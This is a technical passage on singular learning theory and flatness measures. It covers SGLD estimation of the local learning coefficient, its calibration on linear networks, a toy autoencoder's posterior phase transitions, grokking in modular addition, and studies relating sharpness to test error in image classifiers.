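Near a minimum w*, the free energy is about nL_n(w*) + λ log n, so subtracting nL_n(w*) and dividing by log n would give approximately λ. But the free energy is the logarithm of an integral over a region with as many dimensions as the network has parameters, which is too hard to compute. Lau and colleagues replace the free energy with an average that a computer can estimate.

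They first define a probability density over weights near w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The second term localizes the density: a larger γ, the localization strength, keeps the weights closer to w*. The number β is an inverse temperature. A value below 1 weakens the influence of the data, so the density covers a wider region than the ordinary posterior. This is the localized, tempered posterior, and the estimate is

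λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w) over this density − L_n(w*)).

To see why this gives λ, we can ignore the localization and any logarithmic factor. The integral of exp(−nβL) near the minimum is proportional to exp(−nβL(w*)) (nβ)^(−λ). The average of nL is minus the derivative of the integral's logarithm with respect to β, so it equals nL(w*) + λ/β. Subtracting nL(w*) and multiplying by β leaves λ.

This argument works at any temperature for which nβ is large. Lau and colleagues use Watanabe's choice, β = 1/log n, which makes λ/β equal to λ log n, so the average of nL_n matches the free energy to leading order. Watanabe's proof also deals with the random difference between training loss and population loss. The remaining random error in λ̂ is of order √(λ/(2 log n)), or about 6 when λ is 1,000 and n is a million. But his theorem assumes a bounded region of weights, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture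 that a Gaussian localization term gives the same λ under suitable conditions on γ.

The average itself comes from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampling method that Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. Starting at w*, each step changes the weights by

−(ε/2) [nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε,

where ε is the step size and L_m is the loss on a random batch of m examples. The user discards the first part of the chain, called the burn-in, because the loss is still rising from its starting value. Averaging the batch losses over the remaining steps gives the average loss in the formula. The gradient calculation has already produced these losses, so each sample costs about as much as one training step. The user must choose ε, γ, nβ, the batch size, the number of steps and the length of the burn-in.

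### What the estimator returns on a quadratic loss

Suppose the loss near w* is exactly L(w*) + ½ Σ h_i u_i². The localized, tempered posterior is then Gaussian, with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ) along axis i. That direction raises the average loss by ½h_i/(nβh_i + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ h_i/(h_i + α), with α = γ/(nβ).

On a quadratic loss, the estimated LLC is therefore exactly half the effective dimension, where the localization strength γ sets the cutoff. When γ = 0, the estimate is half the Hessian rank, and Bar and colleagues' method is then the same estimator multiplied by two, with 2/σ² in place of nβ.

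The two quantities differ when the loss is not quadratic. For the loss x⁴ without localization, the integral of exp(−nβx⁴) is proportional to (nβ)^(−1/4), so λ̂ is ¼, the true value. The effective dimension is 0 at every cutoff because the second derivative is zero at the minimum. The table gives the estimates that perfect sampling would produce with nβ = 10,000, or about 117,000 examples at Watanabe's temperature. The three values of γ correspond to cutoffs of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1.

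| Loss | True λ | λ̂, γ = 1 | λ̂, γ = 100 | λ̂, γ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.476 |
| 0.0005x² | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| x⁴ | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.180 | 0.023 |
| x²y² | 0.5 | 0.412 | 0.182 | 0.009 |

In the first two rows, the estimate equals half the effective dimension. In the last two, the effective dimension is zero throughout, so the whole estimate comes from higher-order terms. An estimated LLC improves on a soft rank by including these terms, which no measure based on the Hessian does. However, the estimate lacks one of the theoretical advantages of λ, which is that λ needs no cutoff. The second row has the same true λ as the first, but at γ = 100 its estimate is eleven times smaller.

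The length of the chain creates another cutoff, as in Bar and colleagues' method. After T steps from w*, a quadratic direction has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−ε(nβh_i + γ)T) of its final contribution. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used ε = 0.00005, nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and 4,000 steps, of which the first 2,500 were burn-in. The localization alone sets a cutoff of about 0.0003, but a direction with eigenvalue 0.01, thirty times larger, would supply only about 5 percent of its final contribution during the 1,500 steps after burn-in. In a network with many weak directions, the loss would keep rising, but too slowly to notice. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slight upward slope in the loss can mean that the estimate is much too low.

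### Comparison with PAC-Bayes flatness

The PAC-Bayes flatness measure is also an average rise in loss:

average of L_n(w) over q − L_n(w*),

where q is usually a Gaussian centred at w* with the same variance σ² in every direction. On a quadratic loss it equals ½σ² times the trace. Apart from the factor nβ, the LLC estimator differs only in the choice of q. Lau and colleagues point out that the posterior of a singular model is far from Gaussian, which makes the usual choice questionable.

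PAC-Bayes flatness and the estimated LLC can differ greatly even where the posterior is Gaussian. PAC-Bayes flatness uses fixed noise, which moves the weights as far along a steep direction as along a shallow one, so the steep directions dominate the result. The localized, tempered posterior is narrow along steep directions, so each adds at most ½ to the estimated LLC. Loss A from the first section has eigenvalues 100, 1, 0.01 and 0. With nβ again set to 10,000 and γ = 1, its estimated LLC is 1.495, close to the true 1.5. Its PAC-Bayes flatness with σ² = 1/γ = 1, multiplied by the same nβ, is 505,050, and 99 percent of this comes from the direction with eigenvalue 100.

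If γ is very large, the localization term outweighs the data and the posterior becomes the fixed Gaussian with σ² = 1/γ. The two measures then nearly agree, at 0.046 and 0.051 when γ is 10 million. The estimator therefore behaves like the trace when γ is very large. On a quadratic loss, it becomes half the effective dimension and then half the rank as γ decreases. Lau and colleagues warn that a large γ destroys the sampler's sensitivity to the local geometry, and recommend values between 1 and 10 if chains become unstable.

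The localized, tempered posterior is the distribution that minimizes nβ times the average training loss plus the distribution's divergence from a Gaussian with variance 1/γ centered at w*. PAC-Bayes bounds combine the same two terms, but they require a reference distribution chosen independently of the training data. This Gaussian depends on those data because w* is found by training on them, so an LLC estimate does not provide a PAC-Bayes guarantee.

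### Calibration against exact values

Lau and colleagues generated random linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The largest had up to 40 layers and widths of up to 3,000. They drew the weights at random, reduced the rank of about half the matrices, and created data from the resulting function, so that the weights were a known minimum. They obtained estimates for between 54 and 100 networks in each class, and these followed Aoyagi's values closely over the whole range. The agreement also held when they trained the networks on the data and estimated λ at the trained weights.

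Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all minima for the function, but the random weights may lie at a minimum with a larger λ. An estimate that is too low for the actual minimum could therefore look correct. Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing minima whose local learning coefficients they could calculate. They constructed the most degenerate minima in networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also constructed random minima, which are usually less degenerate, but only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation takes too long in larger ones.

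The most degenerate minima are the harder test. At minima that form a smooth surface, λ equals half the Hessian rank, so a correct estimate there doesn't show that the sampler picks up higher-order terms. In a two-layer network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units, 100 outputs and a target of rank 20, half the parameter count is 10,000. At the most degenerate minima of this network, λ is 4,200 and half the Hessian rank is 1,800, so a method that used only the Hessian would miss more than half of λ.

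Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at the less degenerate minima but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. In the networks with about 10 million parameters, some step sizes brought its average error close to zero, but many chains then diverged. RMSProp-SGLD, which scales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, and a similar sampler based on the Adam optimizer were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. In the larger networks, both also ranked pairs of networks by λ more reliably.

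These two adaptive samplers instead overestimated λ at the less degenerate minima, which have the larger λ for a given network and target. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this error. Plain SGLD underestimated λ at the more degenerate minima, so all three samplers tend to exaggerate the difference in λ between the two kinds of minima. Their estimates may therefore rank the minima correctly even when the estimated gap is wrong.

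The calibration also does not cover losses such as x²y⁴, where λ is less than half the codimension of the set of minima, because they do not occur in linear networks of any size. Hitchcock and Hoogland caution against extending their results to other models for this reason.

### Choosing the settings

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not spread far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the chain diverge. To detect such errors, they calculate how often an exact sampling algorithm would accept the proposed steps, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower value means that the steps are too large and should be reduced, although the paper's instructions mistakenly reverse this adjustment. Larger networks needed smaller steps. The step size ε fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷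 in the smallest class to 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the largest, and the number of steps rose from 10,000 to 50,000.

Sampler settings vary widely in later work. In five experiments, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003, γ from 1 to 5 and chains of 400 to 2,000 steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only the sampler on one fixed network and found that the estimate changed log-linearly with γ at several step sizes. A quadratic loss can behave like this if its eigenvalues are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, because every tenfold increase in the cutoff then removes the same number of directions. The paper concludes that comparisons between networks require identical settings and that comparisons with theoretical values are difficult.

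A comparison between two networks can be unfair even with identical settings, because the networks can have different numbers of eigenvalues near the cutoff. The network with the larger estimate at γ = 1 could then have the smaller estimate at γ = 100. Repeating the comparison at several values of γ would show whether the order depends on γ.

One way to choose settings systematically is to look for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant. On a quadratic loss, changing the step size moves the cutoff that the chain length creates, so a plateau suggests that few eigenvalues lie near that cutoff. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* varied the step size and nβ to look for a plateau, and chose an nβ of 30. This corresponds to only about 150 examples at Watanabe's temperature, so the estimate describes the loss surface at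 a coarse tolerance.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes tuning the sampler on linear networks until the estimates matched the exact values. This tuning again favoured RMSProp-SGLD over plain SGLD. For *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), the researchers rejected settings if the loss had large spikes, did not level off or was strongly correlated from step to step, or if independent chains levelled off at different values. They leave open how robust this procedure is.

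A chain can pass such checks and still give a wrong estimate. When Hitchcock and Hoogland applied the samplers to a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no sign of a problem. RMSProp-SGLD failed visibly when the step size was too large, and in the linear networks its estimates were then far above d/2, the largest value λ can have.

A theorem in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) concerns the effect of replacing the data distribution with a simplified one. If the two distributions give similar gradients, two chains, one using each distribution, stay close together with high probability when run with the same random noise. The theorem requires γ to be larger than nβ times the greatest rate at which the gradient can change. Every Hessian eigenvalue in the region is then below the cutoff γ/(nβ), so on a quadratic loss each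 direction adds less than ¼ to the estimate and no direction is counted fully.

### Points that are not minima

The estimator compares the average sampled loss with the loss at w*, so w* should be a minimum. If training has stopped early and the sampler moves to a nearby minimum with loss L_min, the estimate becomes approximately

λ̂ ≈ λ − nβ (L_n(w*) − L_min),

where λ belongs to the minimum that the sampler reached. With 50,000 examples and Watanabe's temperature, nβ is about 4,600. A loss only 0.01 above the minimum then lowers the estimate by 46, and if λ is smaller than that, the estimate is negative.

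Lau and colleagues report negative estimates and suggest a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger γ. Each change keeps the sampler closer to w*, but also makes it more likely to explore too little of the region. The problem especially affects measurements made during training, because a rise in the estimate can mean either that λ has grown or only that the weights have moved closer to a minimum. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) therefore interprets the estimate as the true LLC only when the weights are near a local minimum of the loss that the sampler uses. The behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues avoids the problem, but its λ can differ from that of the training loss.

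### Nonlinear networks

Mathematicians have not yet derived exact values of λ for deep nonlinear networks, so estimates for these networks cannot be checked against them. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) instead compared SGLD with an older sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects its numerical errors. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones. Using small batches therefore caused little error in this network. The agreement does not show that either estimate equals λ, because both samplers used the same formula and temperature. Furman and Lau expect that answering this question will require substantial new mathematics.

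The standard proofs that SGLD samples correctly assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that even linear networks exceed this limit if they have at least two layers, because the loss of an N-layer network is a polynomial of degree 2N. They regard explaining why the sampler works near a minimum as an open theoretical problem. The main unknown is which region of weights a chain effectively covers. In nonlinear networks, the available checks are indirect, such as measuring how coarsely the weights can be rounded before the loss rises.

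## Small networks that switch from one solution to another

The posterior favours the region of parameter space with the smaller nL + λ log n. If region 2 has a lower loss than region 1 (L₂ < L₁) but a higher learning coefficient (λ₂ > λ₁), it holds more of the posterior when

n(L₁ − L₂) > (λ₂ − λ₁) log n.

The left side grows in proportion to n and the right side only as log n, so with enough data the region with the better fit always becomes the more probable one. For a loss difference of 0.01 and a λ difference of 2, the condition is n/log n > 200, and the switch comes near n = 1,460. The switch is fairly gradual. If we ignore all other terms in the free energy, region 2 has 5 percent of the two regions' combined probability at about 1,100 examples and 95 percent at about 1,800.

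Terms that do not grow with n also affect the value of n at which the switch happens. If the constant term in region 2's free energy is higher by 3, the switch happens near n = 1,800 instead.

This switch is a testable form of simplicity bias in the posterior. Whether gradient descent does something similar is a separate question, because it uses a fixed dataset and changes solutions during training, not as n grows.

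### A toy autoencoder

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the prediction on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Theirs has six inputs, two hidden values and 18 parameters. Its output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six biases. In each example, one randomly chosen input has a value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero.

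The columns of W are six arrows in a plane, one for each input. When input j has the value v, output i is ReLU(v W_i·W_j + b_i). Input j therefore leaks into output i if the angle between their arrows is less than 90 degrees. At 90 degrees or more, the ReLU removes the leak. Four arrows at right angles can thus reproduce four inputs perfectly, but a fifth or sixth arrow must be less than 90 degrees from at least one other. Negative biases suppress some of the leak but also distort the correct output.

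Chen and colleagues found that regular polygons are critical points of the loss, meaning points where its slope is zero. In a k-gon, k arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon and the network ignores the remaining inputs. The arrows have length 1 in the 4-gon, 1.17 in the 5-gon and 1.32 in the 6-gon. The 4-gon has a loss of 0.111. The 5-gon always outputs zero for its ignored input, which accounts for 81 percent of its loss. The 5⁺-gon differs only in that it outputs the input's average value, 1/12, which slightly lowers the loss.

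Near these polygons, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. At the 6-gon, the only direction that leaves the loss unchanged is a rotation of all six arrows together, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, as long as the arrow stays short and the bias sufficiently negative. This adds three more such directions and lowers λ to 7. At the 5⁺-gon, the sixth arrow must be zero and its bias must be 1/12, so λ is 8.5 again.

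Differentiating Chen and colleagues' formula for the loss twice gives the Hessian at the same points, and from it the other measures.

| Measure | 5-gon | 5⁺-gon | 6-gon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0687 | 0.0618 | 0.0482 |
| d/2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Trace | 7.20 | 9.57 | 8.86 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 1.06 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| r/2 | 7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Half the effective dimension, α = 1 | 2.02 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
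| Half the effective dimension, α = 0.001 | 6.96 | 8.45 | 8.42 |
| λ | 7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The 5-gon is the simplest of the three by every measure except the parameter count. The 5⁺-gon has the same rank and λ as the 6-gon, but it is more complex by trace, largest eigenvalue and effective dimension, mainly because its sixth bias has a curvature of 2. λ equals half the rank at all three polygons, so any prediction made from λ here could also be made from the rank.

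The 4-gon could in principle separate them, but its arrows meet at exactly 90 degrees, where the ReLU has its kink. The second derivatives there depend on the direction of approach, so the Hessian has no single rank. Chen and colleagues list four values of λ for the 4-gon, from 4 to 5.5, even in the smaller network with four inputs. They rely on sampling estimates for the 4-gons of the six-input network.

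### The posterior switches from the 5-gon to the 6-gon

The 6-gon's loss is 0.0206 lower than the 5-gon's and its learning coefficient is 1.5 higher, which puts the predicted switch near n = 445 before accounting for the prior. Chen and colleagues used a standard Gaussian prior, which gives lower density to the 6-gon because its weights are larger. This adds 2.75 to the 6-gon's free energy relative to the 5-gon's and moves the predicted switch to n = 601.

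To find where the switch actually happens, they drew samples from the posterior at a range of sample sizes, with ten datasets for each size, and sorted the samples by their number of corners and positive biases. The most common solution changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples. If the parameter count were the right measure of complexity, the log n terms would cancel, and the switch would happen near n = 134 because of the prior term alone. The result is therefore evidence for using λ, or half the rank, rather than d/2.

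The close match with 601 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation leaves out two contributions to the constant term, the curvature at each polygon and how far the sixth arrow and its bias can move at the 5-gon. The paper's definitions are also inconsistent, since the stated probability model uses half the squared error but the loss in the calculation is the full squared error. Halving the loss difference would move the predicted switch to about 1,320. The existence and direction of the switch are better supported than its exact position.

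The theory also correctly predicts which solutions never hold most of the posterior. The 5⁺-gon has the same λ as the 6-gon but a higher loss, so it doesn't hold most of the posterior at any n. In a network with five inputs, the posterior similarly moves from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. The 4⁺-gon never holds most of it, even though it has a lower loss than the 4-gon.

### Gradient descent takes another route

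Chen and colleagues then trained the six-input network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting close to a 4-gon so that training would pass through solutions with high loss. Fewer than ten of 30 runs switched solutions. In these runs, the loss stayed at the values of known polygons for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. The switches included 4⁺-gon to 5-gon and 5-gon to 5⁺-gon.

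Chen and colleagues started another 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss again levelled off at the values of known polygons, and solutions with lower loss had higher estimates of λ. The estimates for the most degenerate 4-gons were negative because they used the same sampler settings throughout. They therefore trust the order of these estimates but not their values.

Chen and colleagues propose that every switch in training has a counterpart in the posterior, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Ignoring constant terms, a switch that lowers the loss has a counterpart at some sample size n exactly when it raises the learning coefficient λ. All the observed switches raised the estimated λ, but for two of them the predicted counterpart occurs at such a small n that Chen and colleagues consider the analysis inconclusive.

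The hypothesis allows training to skip some of the posterior's switches, or to make them at a different n. Training never went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which is the posterior's main switch. At n = 1,000, the free energy formula with the prior term gives the 6-gon about 1,700 times the probability of the 5-gon, and the 5-gon about 30 times the probability of the 5⁺-gon. The three have the same order in the posterior samples at that n. Yet in training the network moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, which lowers the loss by 0.007. Gradient descent moves toward lower loss whether or not the region it reaches is large.

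The Hessian helps explain why training can then get stuck at the 5⁺-gon. The loss there curves upward in every direction except the rotation, so the network cannot leave without first increasing its loss. At n = 4,000, even a sampler designed to explore the whole posterior got stuck, because most of its chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely escaped.

### Memorizing and generalizing in modular addition

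In the autoencoder, training moved towards higher λ because the more complex solutions fitted the data better. Grokking provides a test in which the fit to the training data hardly changes. In 2022, Power and colleagues gave this name to a delayed jump in performance on new examples. A network first memorizes its training examples, and begins to answer new ones correctly only after much more training.

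The usual task is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. The network trains on some of the p² possible pairs. It can store each answer separately or learn the rule. Networks that learn the rule often place the p numbers around circles, so that they can add numbers by adding angles.

Once the network has memorized the training set, both solutions have a training loss near zero, so the left side of the inequality is also close to zero. The solution with the lower λ should then have more posterior probability at any sample size large enough for the formula to apply. The theory can therefore explain a preference for the rule only if the rule has the lower λ.

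In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) compared networks that had learned modular addition with networks of the same design trained on a random table of answers. A random table follows no rule, so those networks could only memorize. For modular addition, the estimated λ grew in proportion to p and was about twice the theoretical value for a single circle. For random tables, it grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25, the estimate for random tables matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset.

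This is expected because a network has to store about p² entries to memorize a table, but needs only some weights for each of the p numbers to implement a rule. However, the two kinds of network solved different tasks, whereas the competing solutions in grokking fit the same training data. The estimate for a random table may therefore differ from the λ of a network that has memorized sums.

The networks that learned the rule also differed in how many circles they used. At p = 53 they used four to seven, but their λ estimates were within about 10 percent of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob argue that a count of Hessian eigenvalues would behave differently from λ. If any one circle is enough for a correct answer, changing the weights of another does no harm, and the count could be zero. If each circle is necessary, the count should grow with the number of circles. Their argument is theoretical,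 and they give no measured rank to compare with λ.

### Formulas for the two solutions

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives the learning coefficient λ for memorizing and generalizing solutions in a two-layer network whose K hidden units square their inputs. For the memorizing solution, it assumes that the hidden layer stays at its random starting values and only the output layer learns. If K is larger than 2p − 1 but much smaller than p², λ for this solution is between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. For a generalizing solution that uses the full width of the network and has no special structure, λ is ½K(3p − 1).

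The paper describes grokking as a move from high λ to low λ, but these formulas give the generalizing solution the higher λ. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is between 2,783 and 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing solution, just below 81,408, which is half the parameter count.

The formulas are not strictly comparable, because the one for the memorizing solution treats the hidden layer as fixed and counts only output weights, while the one for the generalizing solution counts both layers. In the full network, changing the hidden weights could also raise the training loss at the memorizing solution, which would increase its λ.

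The generalizing value could also be too high. Each distinct hidden unit that the solution uses contributes 79 to λ, so a solution that used only 35 distinct units would have a λ below the whole memorizing range. The paper's own experiments make this unlikely, because the estimated λ at the end of training grew in proportion to the width, although networks of every width generalized. This suggests that the extra units were not redundant. Panickssery and Vaintrob, by contrast, found that larger networks had only slightly higher estimates. So the formulas do not establish that the rule has the lower λ in this network.

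Nor do they distinguish λ from the Hessian rank, because both formulas apply to minima where λ equals half the rank.

### What changes before test accuracy rises

Estimates of λ during training give more direct evidence. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* estimated λ and the trace of the Hessian during 100 training runs with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units. Both rose to a peak before test accuracy began to climb, then fell as it climbed. After training accuracy and test accuracy had levelled off, the estimated λ kept falling until it reached a plateau, but the trace began to rise.

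The rise in λ before the peak is hard to interpret. A reader of Panickssery and Vaintrob's post objected that their similar curve did not show when generalization began, and that its rise might only reflect the falling training loss. The second objection may be right, because the estimate also rises when the weights merely move closer to a minimum. Panickssery and Vaintrob tried to reduce the problem by preventing the sampler from moving along the gradient.

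The same error cannot easily explain the fall after the peak, because a decreasing training loss would raise the estimate, so the fall is better evidence that the generalizing solution has a lower λ, at least at the tolerance the sampler used.

The trace distinguishes the two solutions during the transition but not reliably afterwards. The paper suggests that continued training with weight decay removes unnecessary structure while making the loss steeper in the directions that remain. Rescaling between the layers could also contribute, since it changes the trace but not the function.

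Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, studied relative flatness, the curvature of one layer corrected for the size of its weights. A low value means a flat solution. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. Relative flatness stayed high while the network memorized and dropped sharply around the time test accuracy began to rise, so it gave no earlier sign of the change.

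They contrasted it with neural collapse, in which the features of all examples in a class gather around a single point and the classes spread evenly apart. Neural collapse began while the network was still only memorizing. Han and colleagues could prevent neural collapse in an image classifier without reducing test accuracy, so it is not necessary for generalization.

These experiments did not test Hessian rank. The estimated λ and relative flatness both distinguish memorizing from generalizing solutions. The estimated λ starts to fall before test accuracy rises, while relative flatness changes at about the same time as test accuracy. The earlier change in λ is still of limited use for forecasting, because one can recognize a peak in λ only after it has started to fall.

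### Does flatness cause the switch?

Han and colleagues tested whether flatness matters for generalization or only accompanies it by training networks with a penalty on flat solutions. They removed the penalty from an image classifier for the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset after 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Test accuracy then rose sharply, much as in grokking, while the relative flatness measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9 by the end of training. When they kept the penalty throughout, accuracy stayed around 60 percent, compared with about 78 percent at best. The difference was smaller on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, at 38 percent against 43 percent.

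Han and colleagues' results support the claim that pushing a network away from flat solutions reduces its accuracy. The results do not support the paper's stronger conclusion that relative flatness is necessary for generalization, because a classifier with 60 percent accuracy on ten classes still generalizes far better than chance. The recovery in accuracy cannot be attributed to removing the penalty alone, because the researchers added standard regularization at the same time.

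The penalty also interferes with fitting the data. Relative flatness depends on how confident the predictions are. In the two-class example with weights 1 and −1, the measure is 0.42, and multiplying both weights by five lowers it to about 0.005 without changing any predicted label. A network can therefore become flatter by becoming more confident, so a penalty on flatness discourages confidence. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty conflicts with the training loss for this reason.

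Opazo's criticism of the upper bound used as the penalty may also apply to the grokking curve. The drop might look different with the corrected measure, but this has not been tested.

Flatness is not sufficient either. Han and colleagues describe a network that groups the training examples tightly by class but places new examples in the wrong groups. Such a network could be flat on the training data and still fail on new data. Their theory excludes this case by assuming that the features of the training examples represent those of new ones. They found that an approximate measure of representativeness improved only as generalization began. The change in the features may therefore explain the jump in test accuracy at least as well as the change in flatness.

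### Why the jump is late

If the rule and the memorized solution have equal training loss and the rule has the lower λ, the free energy formula favours the rule once the dataset is large enough. The formula does not account for the long period in which the network memorizes. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* therefore uses λ only to rank the two solutions and attributes the timing to gradient descent.

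One explanation for the delay is that the output layer learns much faster than the hidden layer, so the network can fit the training data using almost random hidden features before useful ones develop. The memorizing solution comes first because it is quick to reach from the starting weights, whatever its λ.

Noise in gradient descent can make training resemble sampling from a posterior, which would make training more likely to end up in low-λ regions once the training loss is nearly constant. Weight decay could cause the same switch by favouring smaller weights. The experiments don't separate these two causes, so a fall in λ during grokking shows that training reached a solution with lower λ, but not that it did so because λ was lower there.

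## Sharpness and test error in image classifiers

Researchers have studied the link between sharpness and performance on new data most closely in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The usual datasets are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Papers usually report test error, the percentage of new images the network classifies wrongly, or test accuracy, the percentage it gets right.

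### Large batches, 2016 to 2017

Training usually estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples at each step. Larger batches make it easier to spread the work over many processors, but practitioners noticed that networks trained with them did worse on new data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) proposed that large batches lead to sharper minima. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10 percent of the training data. They repeated each run five times and trained until the loss stopped improving.

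They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the trained weights for the highest loss. Each weight w could change by up to 0.001(|w| + 1), and they expressed the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the original loss. The table gives their results for five image classifiers.

| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
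|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

In every row, the large batch gave a sharper minimum and lower accuracy, but a larger rise in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On handwritten digits, sharpness rose about 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network sharpness rose about ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

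Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima. Two of their observations fit poorly with the idea that sharpness directly causes the lower accuracy of large-batch training. For the shallow CIFAR-10 network, accuracy dropped markedly once batches exceeded about 500 images, but the rise in sharpness slowed at around the same batch size. Methods such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, also narrowed the accuracy gap, but large-batch training still reached relatively sharp minima.

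Batch size affects more than sharpness. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the data takes 196 weight updates with batches of 256 but only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that small-batch training also moves the weights further from their starting point. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments that traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of updates and eliminated it by adjusting that number. Other experiments used batches of up to 8,192 images on ImageNet without losing accuracy, by setting the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and increasing it to that level gradually at the start of training.

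### Comparisons of many measures, 2019 to 2023

If an experiment varies only the batch size, any quantity that changes with batch size will correlate with test error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues therefore varied seven training choices: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimizer and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, stopping each at the same training loss, and computed over 40 measures for each network.

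Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by how well it ordered pairs of networks. They used Kendall's τ, the fraction of pairs in the right order minus the fraction in the wrong order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one. A measure can get a fairly high τ without explaining much. In these experiments, a measure that reflected only the depth of the network, and was otherwise random, would have scored 0.362. They therefore also calculated τ within groups of networks that differed in a single training choice and averaged the results over all seven choices, which reduced the depth measure's score to 0.11.

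Sharpness measures did best overall. Several measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and one of them, the product of the layers' largest singular values, tended to rank the networks in reverse. Even the successful measures put many pairs of networks in the wrong order. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites averaged scores of 0.360 and 0.398 for two measures from the study that combine sharpness with weight size, which means that about 68 and 70 percent of the pairs were in the right order. Leaving out the weight size made little difference.

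A measure that does well on average can still fail completely in some settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) examined 24 measures, mostly from the same collection, using 1.6 million ranking comparisons. For every measure, it found at least one experimental setting in which the measure always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90 percent of the settings on SVHN, but none was reliable across both SVHN and CIFAR-10. A later position paper, *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025), addresses the same problem.

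In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer training methods and with sharpness measures that correct for rescaled layers. They found a clear positive correlation between sharpness and test error within some restricted groups, such as one type of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with one form of data augmentation, but not across all the networks together. The correlation was much weaker for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and was sometimes negative. They advise against claiming, even as a general correlation, that flatter minima generalize better, because the result depends on the data, the architecture and whether training starts from random or pretrained weights.

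### Sharpness-aware minimization

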